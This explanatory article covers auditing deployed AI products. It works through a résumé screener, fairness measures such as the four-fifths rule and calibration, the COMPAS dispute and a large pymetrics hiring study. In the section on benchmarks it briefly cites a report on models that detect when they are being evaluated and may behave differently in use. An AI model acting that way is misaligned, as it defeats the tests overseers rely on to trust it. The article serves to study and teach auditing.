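# Auditing bias and reliability in deployed AI products

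## What an audit of a deployed AI product examines

An AI audit is a documented check of a system against stated criteria, done so that someone is accountable for the result. Auditors of deployed products examine systems people already encounter, such as software that ranks job applicants, answers customers or scores loan requests. They check whether the product treats groups of people differently, whether the running system is the one its operator declared and tested, and whether it performs reliably. The field takes much of its vocabulary from corporate auditing and much of its method from social-science experiments on discrimination.

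### One application, from upload to recruiter

A résumé screener reads job applications and decides which ones move forward. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes the parts of a screener built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to read and write language. An applicant for a software job uploads a file. An intake step prepares the text and sends it to the model with the job requirements (such as backend experience, REST APIs, SQL and automated testing) and the employer's screening rules. The model returns a judgment, such as a suitability score from 0 to 100. A cutoff turns the score into a yes or a no, the system stores the assessment, and a recruiter reviews the applications that passed.

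Problems can start at any of these steps. If intake drops the line about SQL, the model marks down a qualified engineer because of a file-handling fault. At the scoring step, the applicant's name may affect the score. Roy and colleagues tested identical résumés with different Indian surnames, including surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects. Overall, the surname group made no statistically significant difference. But one model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave a mid-level IT résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar (a protected-group surname) and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, while in other comparisons the protected-group surname scored higher. The full set of results looks more like inconsistent scoring than the bias an employer would infer from the first pair alone. Inconsistent scoring needs a different fix, but it still harms the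 applicant who received 55 points.

Another problem is that a cutoff chosen for one model may not suit a different one. Roy and colleagues looked for the score cutoff that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no recommendations. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An employer might settle on 73 while the screener runs on DeepSeek, and the vendor might later switch to MiniMax without telling anyone. With the cutoff unchanged, applicants who score between 53 and 72 would fail, although MiniMax would tend to shortlist them if asked for a yes-or-no recommendation.

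The recruiter who makes the final decision does not reliably catch such errors. Roy and colleagues cite experimental evidence that biased LLM recommendations change reviewers' decisions. Their own figures come from 210 artificial résumés and an experimental screener, so they show how faults arise but not how often they occur in employers' live systems.

### The product and its qualities

The AI product is the whole system a person meets: the model, its instructions and data sources, the thresholds, the interface, and the staff who act on the output. An older dispute over Amazon's face-recognition software shows why auditors define it so broadly. The American Civil Liberties Union ran the software on members of Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers should have set the confidence threshold at 99%, and they answered that they had used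 the product's default of 80%. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) argues from this case that audits are most meaningful when they assess a system as people actually use it.

An auditor examines three qualities of the product: bias, integrity and reliability. Bias is a difference in how the product treats groups of people, such as a screener that scores women lower than equally qualified men. Integrity means that the running system is the same as the one declared and tested, so the unannounced switch from DeepSeek to MiniMax breaks it. Reliability is how dependably the product performs across repeats, rewordings, faults and time. It differs from average accuracy, because a screener can be right 90% of the time and still score the same applicant differently on different days. A product can also have one of these qualities without another. For example,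 a reliable product may give the same biased score every time.

Integrity has received the least attention of the three. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model, found in literature searches that ended in late 2024. Technical performance appeared in 69% of them, lack of bias in 45% and consistency in 40%. "Compatibility", which includes confirming that software versions match, was the closest to an integrity check and appeared in about 10%.

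### How an audit differs from a benchmark and from monitoring

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers run on a model, usually before release, to measure it and compare it with others. Even a thorough benchmark can miss everything described in the last few paragraphs, because it does not include the employer's cutoff or the recruiter's habits. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. Benchmarks can also be gamed. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars passed emissions tests that they failed on the road. Similarly, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, points to models that detect when someone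 is evaluating them and so may behave differently in use.

Monitoring begins once the product is running. Rao and colleagues define it broadly as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, of a system in at least partial operation. Read literally, this definition includes audits. In practice, an operator monitors to notice problems, while an auditor sets out criteria, gathers evidence for a stated period and reaches a conclusion that others can hold the company to. The distinction is not sharp, since monitoring logs make good audit evidence and Vadlamani and colleagues want auditing itself to become continuous.

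### Ground truth, errors and uncertainty

To say that a screener made a mistake, an auditor needs ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the real outcome to score an output against. A weather forecast can be checked the next day, but ground truth for hiring is harder to establish. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) notes that earlier work checked models against human ratings or against the people a firm had already hired, and both carry over any errors in those earlier judgments. Judges also disagree with one another. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three LLMs standing in for recruiters reached different verdicts on 39% of résumés.

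One solution is to build the correct answer into the test. Roy and colleagues started with résumés that met every requirement, then deleted some of the required qualifications, so the altered version should be weaker. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) measures how often screeners give the stronger candidate in such pairs the higher score. The correct answers are still somewhat uncertain, since the 15 experts who checked the résumés for Roy and colleagues agreed with the intended judgments 81% of the time on average.

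Given ground truth, errors come in two kinds. Take 100 invented applicants, 30 of them qualified:

| | Screener passes | Screener rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Not qualified | 8 | 62 | 70 |

The screener rejects 6 of the 30 qualified people. These are false negatives, and the false negative rate is 20%. It also passes 8 of the 70 unqualified people. These are false positives, and the false positive rate is about 11%. The choice of denominator matters, because the same 8 people make up 25% of the 32 who passed. "Positive" here means only that the system's output was yes, so which error is harmful depends on the product. In a fraud detector, for example, a false positive is an honest customer under suspicion.

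The 20% error rate comes from a sample of 30 people, and another 30 would have given a somewhat different number. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. Auditors usually compute it at 95%, meaning that if they drew many samples and computed a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. With 6 errors among 30 people, the interval runs from about 10% to 37%. With 60 among 300, the rate is still 20%, but the interval narrows to roughly 16% to 25%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that when auditors skip this step and compare a single figure with a fixed threshold, they raise false alarms about small groups, where rates vary more from sample to sample, and miss real disparities in large ones.

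### Who audits, and what they can see

The auditor may be the company itself, a contractor it pays, or an outsider with no contract. In-house teams mostly want to improve the product, check it against regulations and avoid embarrassment, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). Outsiders include regulators, academics, journalists and non-profit groups.

The labels for auditors are inconsistent. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls a contractor paid by the company a "second-party" auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the same contractor "external" and keeps "third-party" for auditors the company has not hired. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) counts an audit on a company's behalf as internal and uses "second party" for a customer who checks a supplier. A reader who sees "third-party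 audit" in a press release should therefore ask who paid the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) similarly notes that some people call a hired consultant a third party, though the fee may disqualify the work as external oversight.

Access varies with the auditor. Outside researchers typically have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the model's internals. Grey-box access adds documents and test protocols under controlled conditions. White-box access extends to the model's internals and training process, which in-house teams may see in full.

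### The stages of an audit

Suppose a city agency wants an audit of the screener it uses to hire software staff. The first step is to set the scope, which specifies the model version, instructions, cutoff, jobs and months to examine. *AI auditing* (2024) adds a step that financial auditors would not need, "harms discovery", in which the auditor works out whom the product might hurt and how. If the agency limits the scope to the model's scores, the audit's findings cannot cover intake or the recruiters.

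Criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. They range from general published principles to specific thresholds such as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb about how far selection rates may differ between groups. Sometimes a law sets them, as New York City's hiring audit law does. The choice of criteria can determine the audit's conclusion, so an auditor who makes that choice after seeing the results can select the conclusion too. For example, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, it found racial disparities in false positive rates and argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that COMPAS was calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score carried the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues report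 that an auditing tool confirmed both claims.

Evidence includes design documents, logs of past decisions and whatever ground truth exists. Under ISO's guidelines, it must be verifiable and will generally be a sample, since audits have limited time and money. Davis and colleagues add a condition from aviation, where inspectors test for system-level faults in the whole system. A claim about the agency's screener therefore needs evidence from the screener itself, and the vendor's test results for the model alone are not enough.

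The auditor then tests the product by running chosen inputs through it to produce new evidence. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of them at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, did this in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They generated résumés, added one personal signal at a time, such as age, sex or a disability, and checked whether it moved the candidate across the shortlist cutoff. They deliberately included unqualified candidates, because a test that uses only qualified ones can catch wrongful demotions but not wrongful promotions.

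Analysis turns the outputs into rates, intervals and findings. Yashwant and colleagues made 90 comparisons in their demonstration. If each carries a 5% risk of a false alarm, a fair product will produce four or five on average, so they applied a statistical correction for multiple tests. Changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within tolerance for every personal signal. However, two ranking measures gave borderline results, one of them on the neutral résumés, which carried no personal signal. That result cannot be a reaction to a group, so it points to the ranking itself.

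The audit report should give outside readers enough information to judge how far to trust its conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the largest AI developers, lists what a report should contain: the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which they hold, and recommended fixes. For the screener, one condition would be that the vendor keeps the same model. Under ISO's guidelines, auditors should also report serious obstacles and any unresolved disagreements with the organisation being audited.

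In the follow-up, the auditor checks whether the auditee made the repairs and whether they worked. Delay is harmful when a product is already in use, because the agency keeps rejecting people while the vendor looks for a fix.

### Where the method came from

In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination, when they had few laws to invoke and relied on persuasion. By the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development was sponsoring large studies in which matched testers, alike except for race, looked for homes. Researchers later used written applications instead of testers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. According to NBER's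 *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, an applicant with a white name needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while an applicant with an African-American name needed to send about 15.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying this design to online platforms. It noted that an audit of an algorithm usually concerns one company's system, whereas the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general and drew no conclusion about any one of them.

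A matched-résumé study measures only one step in hiring, normally the callback. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 such studies, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The analysis found substantial further discrimination after the callback. An AI audit that uses this method has the same limitation. Even if an auditor finds no bias in a screener's scores, applicants could still face discrimination from the recruiter or in the interview.

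## Comparing outcomes between groups of people

Once an AI product has been in use for a while, an auditor can also study the records of real people, not just invented applicants like those in matched-résumé studies. The auditor divides people by sex, race or another trait and compares what happened to each group. Choosing a measure is harder than calculating it, because there are several reasonable ones and a product can pass one while failing another.

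### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest comparison uses the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a screener passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8.

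That figure is exactly the threshold that US agencies set in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The screener narrowly meets the threshold. If it had passed 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying, since the ratio leaves out people who never apply. If a larger gap comes from small numbers, it may not count. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), a technical document from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, discussed how to assess AI selection tools for adverse impact.

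The impact ratio can mislead when selection rates are very high or very low. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of 0.92 looks acceptable, yet the second group is refused five times as often (10% against 2%). If an employer shortlists 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio of 0.5 looks alarming, although the rates differ by only one percentage point. An auditor should therefore report the rates along with the ratio.

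A big practical advantage of selection rates is that they require no ground truth. An auditor only needs to know who applied, who passed and which group each person belonged to. But without ground truth, the auditor cannot determine whether the screener rejected the right people.

### Error rates and calibration

If the auditor knows who was qualified, they can compare the product's mistakes between groups. A product has equal error rates if its false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR, or miss rate) are each the same for every group.

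Another approach starts from the people who passed and works backwards. The positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of them who really were qualified:

PPV = qualified people who pass ÷ all people who pass

Statisticians call it predictive parity when this share is equal across groups. Calibration by group is the same idea applied to every score separately. For each score s, it requires

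P(qualified | score = s, group A) = P(qualified | score = s, group B)

where P(… | …) means the probability of the first thing given the second. If 60% of the men who score 70 are qualified, then 60% of the women who score 70 should be too.

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a particular cutoff, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. With a cutoff of 50, for example, most of the men who pass might score in the 90s and most of the women who pass in the 50s. The men who pass would then be more likely to be qualified, even though a given score means the same thing for both sexes.

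### Why the measures conflict

Even a good product generally cannot satisfy all of these measures at once when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who are actually qualified. This can be proved with a few lines of algebra.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN qualified people, and the screener passes pN × (1 − FNR) of them. Precision fixes how many unqualified people pass alongside them: for every qualified person who passes, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV unqualified ones. At a precision of 0.8, that is one for every four. Dividing the number of unqualified people who pass by the (1 − p)N unqualified people in the group gives Chouldechova's formula:

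FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are identical. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so different base rates force different false positive rates. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the false positive rate is 0.20 in a group with a base rate of 0.5, and 0.05 in a group with a base rate of 0.2. In numbers of people:

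| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and passed | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and passed | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate (FNR) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The impact ratio here is 0.4, so the screener also fails the four-fifths rule badly.

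Suppose the vendor tries to fix this by raising group B's false positive rate to 20% while leaving the miss rate unchanged. Now 160 unqualified members of group B pass, along with the 160 qualified ones. The two groups' error rates are equal, but precision in group B has fallen to 50%, so a recruiter has much less reason to trust a pass from group B. Selection rates are still unequal, at 50% for group A and 32% for group B. To equalise those too, the screener would have to pass 500 people from group B, of whom at most 200 could be qualified.

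The conflict disappears in two cases: when base rates are equal, or when the screener makes no mistakes. A screener that makes no mistakes has zero for both error rates and 100% precision for every group, but its selection rates still differ if base rates do.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Chouldechova worked this out in response to the argument over COMPAS. In COMPAS, a "positive" is a high-risk rating, which is bad for the defendant. ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have been rated low risk. The tool's defenders pointed to calibration, and its developer, Northpointe, showed that it also satisfied predictive parity.

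Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and traced the conflict to base rates. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. According to the formula, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, even with equal precision and equal miss rates. The miss rate was also lower for Black defendants, which widened the gap further. Some critics had argued that ProPublica set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, at 4 on a ten-point scale, and should have used 7. Chouldechova found a significant imbalance at 7 too.

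Northpointe could not have equalised the error rates without giving up predictive parity, unless its tool predicted almost perfectly. The algebra does not show which of the two the courts should prefer. It also treats the recorded base rates as accurate. If the police catch a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in another, recorded reoffending will exaggerate the difference between the groups, and a tool can be perfectly calibrated to those distorted records.

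### What each measure commits an auditor to

An auditor who compares selection rates assumes that groups would pass at similar rates if nothing were wrong, so a gap needs explaining. Chouldechova considers comparing selection rates natural for employment and admissions, where the law may require something like it, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

Requiring equal error rates is meant to be fair to the individual being judged. A qualified woman should run the same risk of rejection as a qualified man, regardless of how qualified other women are. But the auditor then has to trust the ground truth about who is qualified. If it comes from managers who underrated women, some of the screener's wrongful rejections of women will count as correct.

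Precision and calibration suit a recruiter or judge who reads the output and wants it to mean the same thing for everyone. An auditor who chooses them accepts that selection rates and error rates may differ widely between groups. A calibrated score can also be very crude. For example, a screener that ignored the résumés and gave every applicant their group's base rate as a score would be calibrated, but if group B had the lower base rate, its best applicant would score below the worst applicant in group A.

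How much an unequal error rate matters depends on what people do with the output. Chouldechova considers a court that gives high-risk defendants a heavier penalty and low-risk defendants a lighter one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between two groups is then

(heavier penalty − lighter penalty) × difference in false positive rates

If people rated high risk serve 12 months and others serve 6, the false positive rates of 20% and 5% in the table mean that members of group A who would never have reoffended serve 0.9 months more on average than such people in the other group. If the court used the same ratings to offer help with housing or drug treatment, people wrongly rated high risk would receive a benefit.

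All these measures compare only outcomes, and equal outcomes can come from unequal treatment. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two effects cancel. To detect this, Ferrara's method calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict a person's group from those contributions alone. If the predictions beat chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. This is a demanding standard, because if men and women differ in years of experience and the screener uses experience, the second model might beat chance for that reason alone.

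### Telling a real gap from chance

The women in the first example passed at 40% and the men at 50%, but there were only 100 of each. To judge whether chance could have produced the gap, auditors often use a two-proportion z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ p̂ × (1 − p̂) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the gap that chance would typically produce if the two groups had the same true rate. By convention, a z of 1.96 or more (in either direction) is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a value that large only about 5% of the time.

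For the 100 men and 100 women, p̂ is 0.45 and z is 1.42, which is not significant. With 1,000 of each and the same rates, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but z is 4.49, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference.

The ratio and the test can each mislead when used alone. If a fair screener passes half of all applicants, and an auditor looks at 50 men and 50 women, one sex will have an impact ratio below 0.8 roughly a quarter of the time. An older simulation study, *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, found that these false alarms were common and that adding a significance test removed many of them. In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If 10,000 men pass at 50% and 10,000 women pass at 48%, z is 2.83, though the ratio is 0.96 and few people would call the gap substantial. Auditors therefore often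 require both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant z.

A product can be unfair even when a test finds no statistically significant difference between groups. Ferrara proposes that auditors calculate the smallest gap they could detect in a group of a given size, and describes a "no-power zone" in which there is too little data to reject fairness, no matter how the product behaves.

An auditor who tests many jobs at once also has to correct for the extra false alarms, as Yashwant and colleagues did for their 90 comparisons. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the share of flagged jobs that are false alarms. The auditor first converts each z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the kth of m p-values with a threshold of (k ÷ m) × 0.05. They then flag the last job whose p-value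 is at or below its threshold, along with every job before it.

For example, suppose five jobs have p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.035, 0.041 and 0.300, and their thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Only the first two p-values are below their thresholds, so the auditor flags those two jobs. Without the correction, the auditor would have flagged the first four. The correction may therefore have missed real bias in one or both of the jobs it dropped.

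### How pooling hides a disparity

Testing many jobs separately takes more work than adding them all together, and it leaves fewer people in each comparison. Adding them together can make a disparity vanish, though. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for each of two jobs:

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
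| Job 2 | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
| Both jobs pooled | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and each gap is statistically significant, with a z of 2.89. The pooled figures show no gap. But group B applicants are still at a disadvantage for job 1, which matters especially if job 1 is in finance and job 2 is in a warehouse.

Pooling results across jobs can also create a disparity between groups when no individual job has one. Suppose 60% of applicants pass for one job and 20% pass for another, and these rates are the same in both groups. If 80 of 100 people in group A apply for the easier job and 20 apply for the harder one, while group B does the reverse, then 52 people pass from group A and 28 from group B. The pooled impact ratio is 0.54 because more of group B applied for the harder job.

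### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far of a hiring product in real use, found the first of these two effects. It used records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the research agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information before publication but could not block the findings.

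Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics uses to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Pymetrics recommends applicants who score above 0.5, which is 58% of them in the average position. The employer will probably never look at applications from people who score below 0.5.

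Bommasani and colleagues first pooled results across all positions and employers. The lowest selection rate was 52.5%, for Black applicants, and the highest was 58.3%, for white applicants, giving an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled results in the same way and also found nothing that would invite scrutiny under US law.

The new study then analyzed each position separately. It counted adverse impact only where a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was still significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

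| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications going to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions, out of 1,746, that had enough race data. Before the correction, the share was 17.6%. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much for enforcement, since an agency can choose individual employers to investigate.

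The share of applications is much higher than the share of positions because the affected positions were popular, with about 490 applications each from Black applicants. Part of the difference may be statistical, since a gap is easier to detect where more people apply. If the Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions had passed at the rate of the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact, but in the paper 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 31%.

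Even moderate pooling hid the problem. When the researchers grouped positions by occupation, such as management or sales, nearly every group passed. The exception was architecture and engineering, where the ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Splitting people into finer groups revealed more adverse impact. When the researchers compared applicants by sex alone, they found adverse impact against women in only 17 positions. But 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against them, measured against the combination of race and sex with the highest selection rate.

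About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. Bommasani and colleagues left these people out rather than guess their race. They expect their results to understate the problem, because some affected applicants went uncounted and positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race dropped out of the analysis. That argument is good for the number of people affected but weaker for percentages such as the 10.62%, which could move either way if the people who left the question blank fared differently from those who answered it. Using the most selected group as the comparison is another reason for caution, because in a small pool that group ranks first partly by luck, which lowers every other group's ratio. The significance test and the correction guard against some of that.

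The adverse impact is surprising because pymetrics says it removes bias before a model goes into use. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes the company's claim that it checks each candidate model against the four-fifths rule and retrains it if necessary. In research funded by pymetrics, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company did constrain them this way. Bommasani and colleagues do not establish why adverse impact appeared anyway. One likely reason is that a model can pass groups at equal rates in its test data but at unequal rates among the people who actually apply for a given job.

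Auditors should therefore test each position separately, which is also how the US guidelines treat adverse impact. New York City's official example for its hiring audits, however, appears to combine data from different employers.

The data end in 2022 and come from one vendor, pymetrics, whose games work quite differently from a résumé screener. The researchers could not see whom the employers hired, or whether the people pymetrics recommended were good at their jobs.

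### Applicants rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues used the same records to study a harm that comparing groups would not reveal. When many employers use one vendor, a person who scores badly on its models may be rejected repeatedly. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so any new application within that time reused their earlier results. Some employers also shared a model, so a person who applied to two of them within that time received the same score from both.

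Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been independent and each position had rejected the average 41.8% of its applicants, about 3% would have been rejected by all four. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, were rejected by all ten. But at every number of applications, the researchers found more people rejected by all their positions than independence would predict. They calculated that prediction using each position's actual rejection rate rather than the average used here.

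Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. Total rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if firms decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess of total rejections they found may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor. The comparison is suggestive, but the economists designed their résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Some of the people whom pymetrics' models rejected ten times may have been weak candidates whom ten separate vendors might also have rejected. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicant quality.

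They also ran a simulation to find out whether anyone would be rejected by every model. They asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 people. Each was recommended by at least 52 models. But few people apply for hundreds of jobs, and 84% of the applicants in the data had applied for just one. If people applied only for positions connected to their real choices through shared applicants, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

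### Whether a disparity proves unfairness

Many people object to drawing any conclusion about fairness from unequal selection rates, because legitimate job requirements can favour one group. If a software job needs SQL, and a smaller share of the women who apply know it than of the men, a screener that checks for SQL will pass a smaller share of the women. In the worked example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the screener was equally precise in both groups and missed the same share of qualified people in each, yet its impact ratio was 0.4.

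US law has never treated a disparity alone as enough to prove illegal discrimination. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes disparate impact as inadvertent discrimination that is unjustified or avoidable. In a disparate impact case, the person complaining must first show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

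In June 2026 the US Justice Department argued for making each of these steps much harder for the person complaining. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) holds that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related, and that only practices with no plausible connection to the job should create liability. It adds that statistical gaps have many innocent causes, and that nearly every qualification puts some group at a disadvantage. It also argues that employers who fear being sued over such gaps will choose people by race to avoid them. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it. The Supreme Court ruled that doing so was illegal.

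Former leaders of the federal equal employment agencies disagree, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They argue that the Supreme Court has long held that the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact can operate together, and that the Justice Department relied on one justice's solo opinion in the New Haven case while ignoring how the majority had resolved the conflict. The majority allowed an employer to take race-based action to avoid a disparate impact only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House, for review, a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that withdrawal would not end liability for disparate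 impact, because that liability does not come from the guidelines.

Whatever the courts decide about liability, an auditor still has to interpret a gap between groups, and can check whether the selection criteria are related to the job. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact, the employer required a high school diploma and a passing score on a general intelligence test, neither of which had a significant connection to job performance. If the employer could have presumed that its criteria were job-related, it would not have had to find this out. It is still unclear whether pymetrics's criteria are job-related. The company uses models to identify people whose game results resemble those of current employees, but Bommasani and colleagues had no evidence on whether such people do the job better.

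An auditor with decent ground truth can also check the argument from base rates. A group having fewer qualified people does not explain why a screener would reject its qualified members more often. If 80% of qualified men pass and only 60% of qualified women do, the employer needs some other explanation, such as the qualified men exceeding the requirements by more.

Ferrara offers a test for cases where the auditor can see applicants' details and their final ranking but not how the model works. It removes the part of the ranking that legitimate features can explain, then checks whether the remainder is still related to sex or race. The result depends on which features the auditor accepts as legitimate. If an employer rewards prestigious internships, and those internships went mainly to men for unfair reasons, then controlling for internships will hide the disparity even though the women are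 still rejected.

Treating an equal selection rate as the goal is also risky. Raghavan and Kim (2024) note that courts use these statistical tests after the fact to decide whether a practice deserves further scrutiny, whereas developers who adopt them as fairness metrics use them in advance, as a target for the model. A developer can meet this target without finding any more qualified people in the disadvantaged group. In the worked example, the screener could reach an impact ratio of 1.0 by passing 340 unqualified members of group B while still rejecting the same 40 qualified ones.

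## Bias tests for products built on language models

To compare selection rates or error rates, an auditor needs a clear decision about each person and a record of each person's group. Chatbots and writing tools usually provide neither. One user may ask a chatbot for a cover letter, a recipe and advice on asking for a raise, and none of the answers is a decision about the user. The company often doesn't know the user's race or sex, but the model may have clues. Even when a user turns off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, the model often has access to their full name and approximate location, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit from Princeton. A product can therefore treat groups differently without producing statistics that would show it.

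Auditors get around this by writing the inputs themselves, so that they control which traits appear.

### A paired test, step by step

A paired test submits two inputs that differ only in a personal trait and compares the outputs. It is the matched-résumé experiment with a model in place of the employer. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a paired test on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

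One bias test used a template to pair about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs with invented candidates, each with a degree, a grade average and previous jobs. The prompt instructed the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

For each advertisement, the researchers created four pairs of candidates, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers gave the model each candidate separately.

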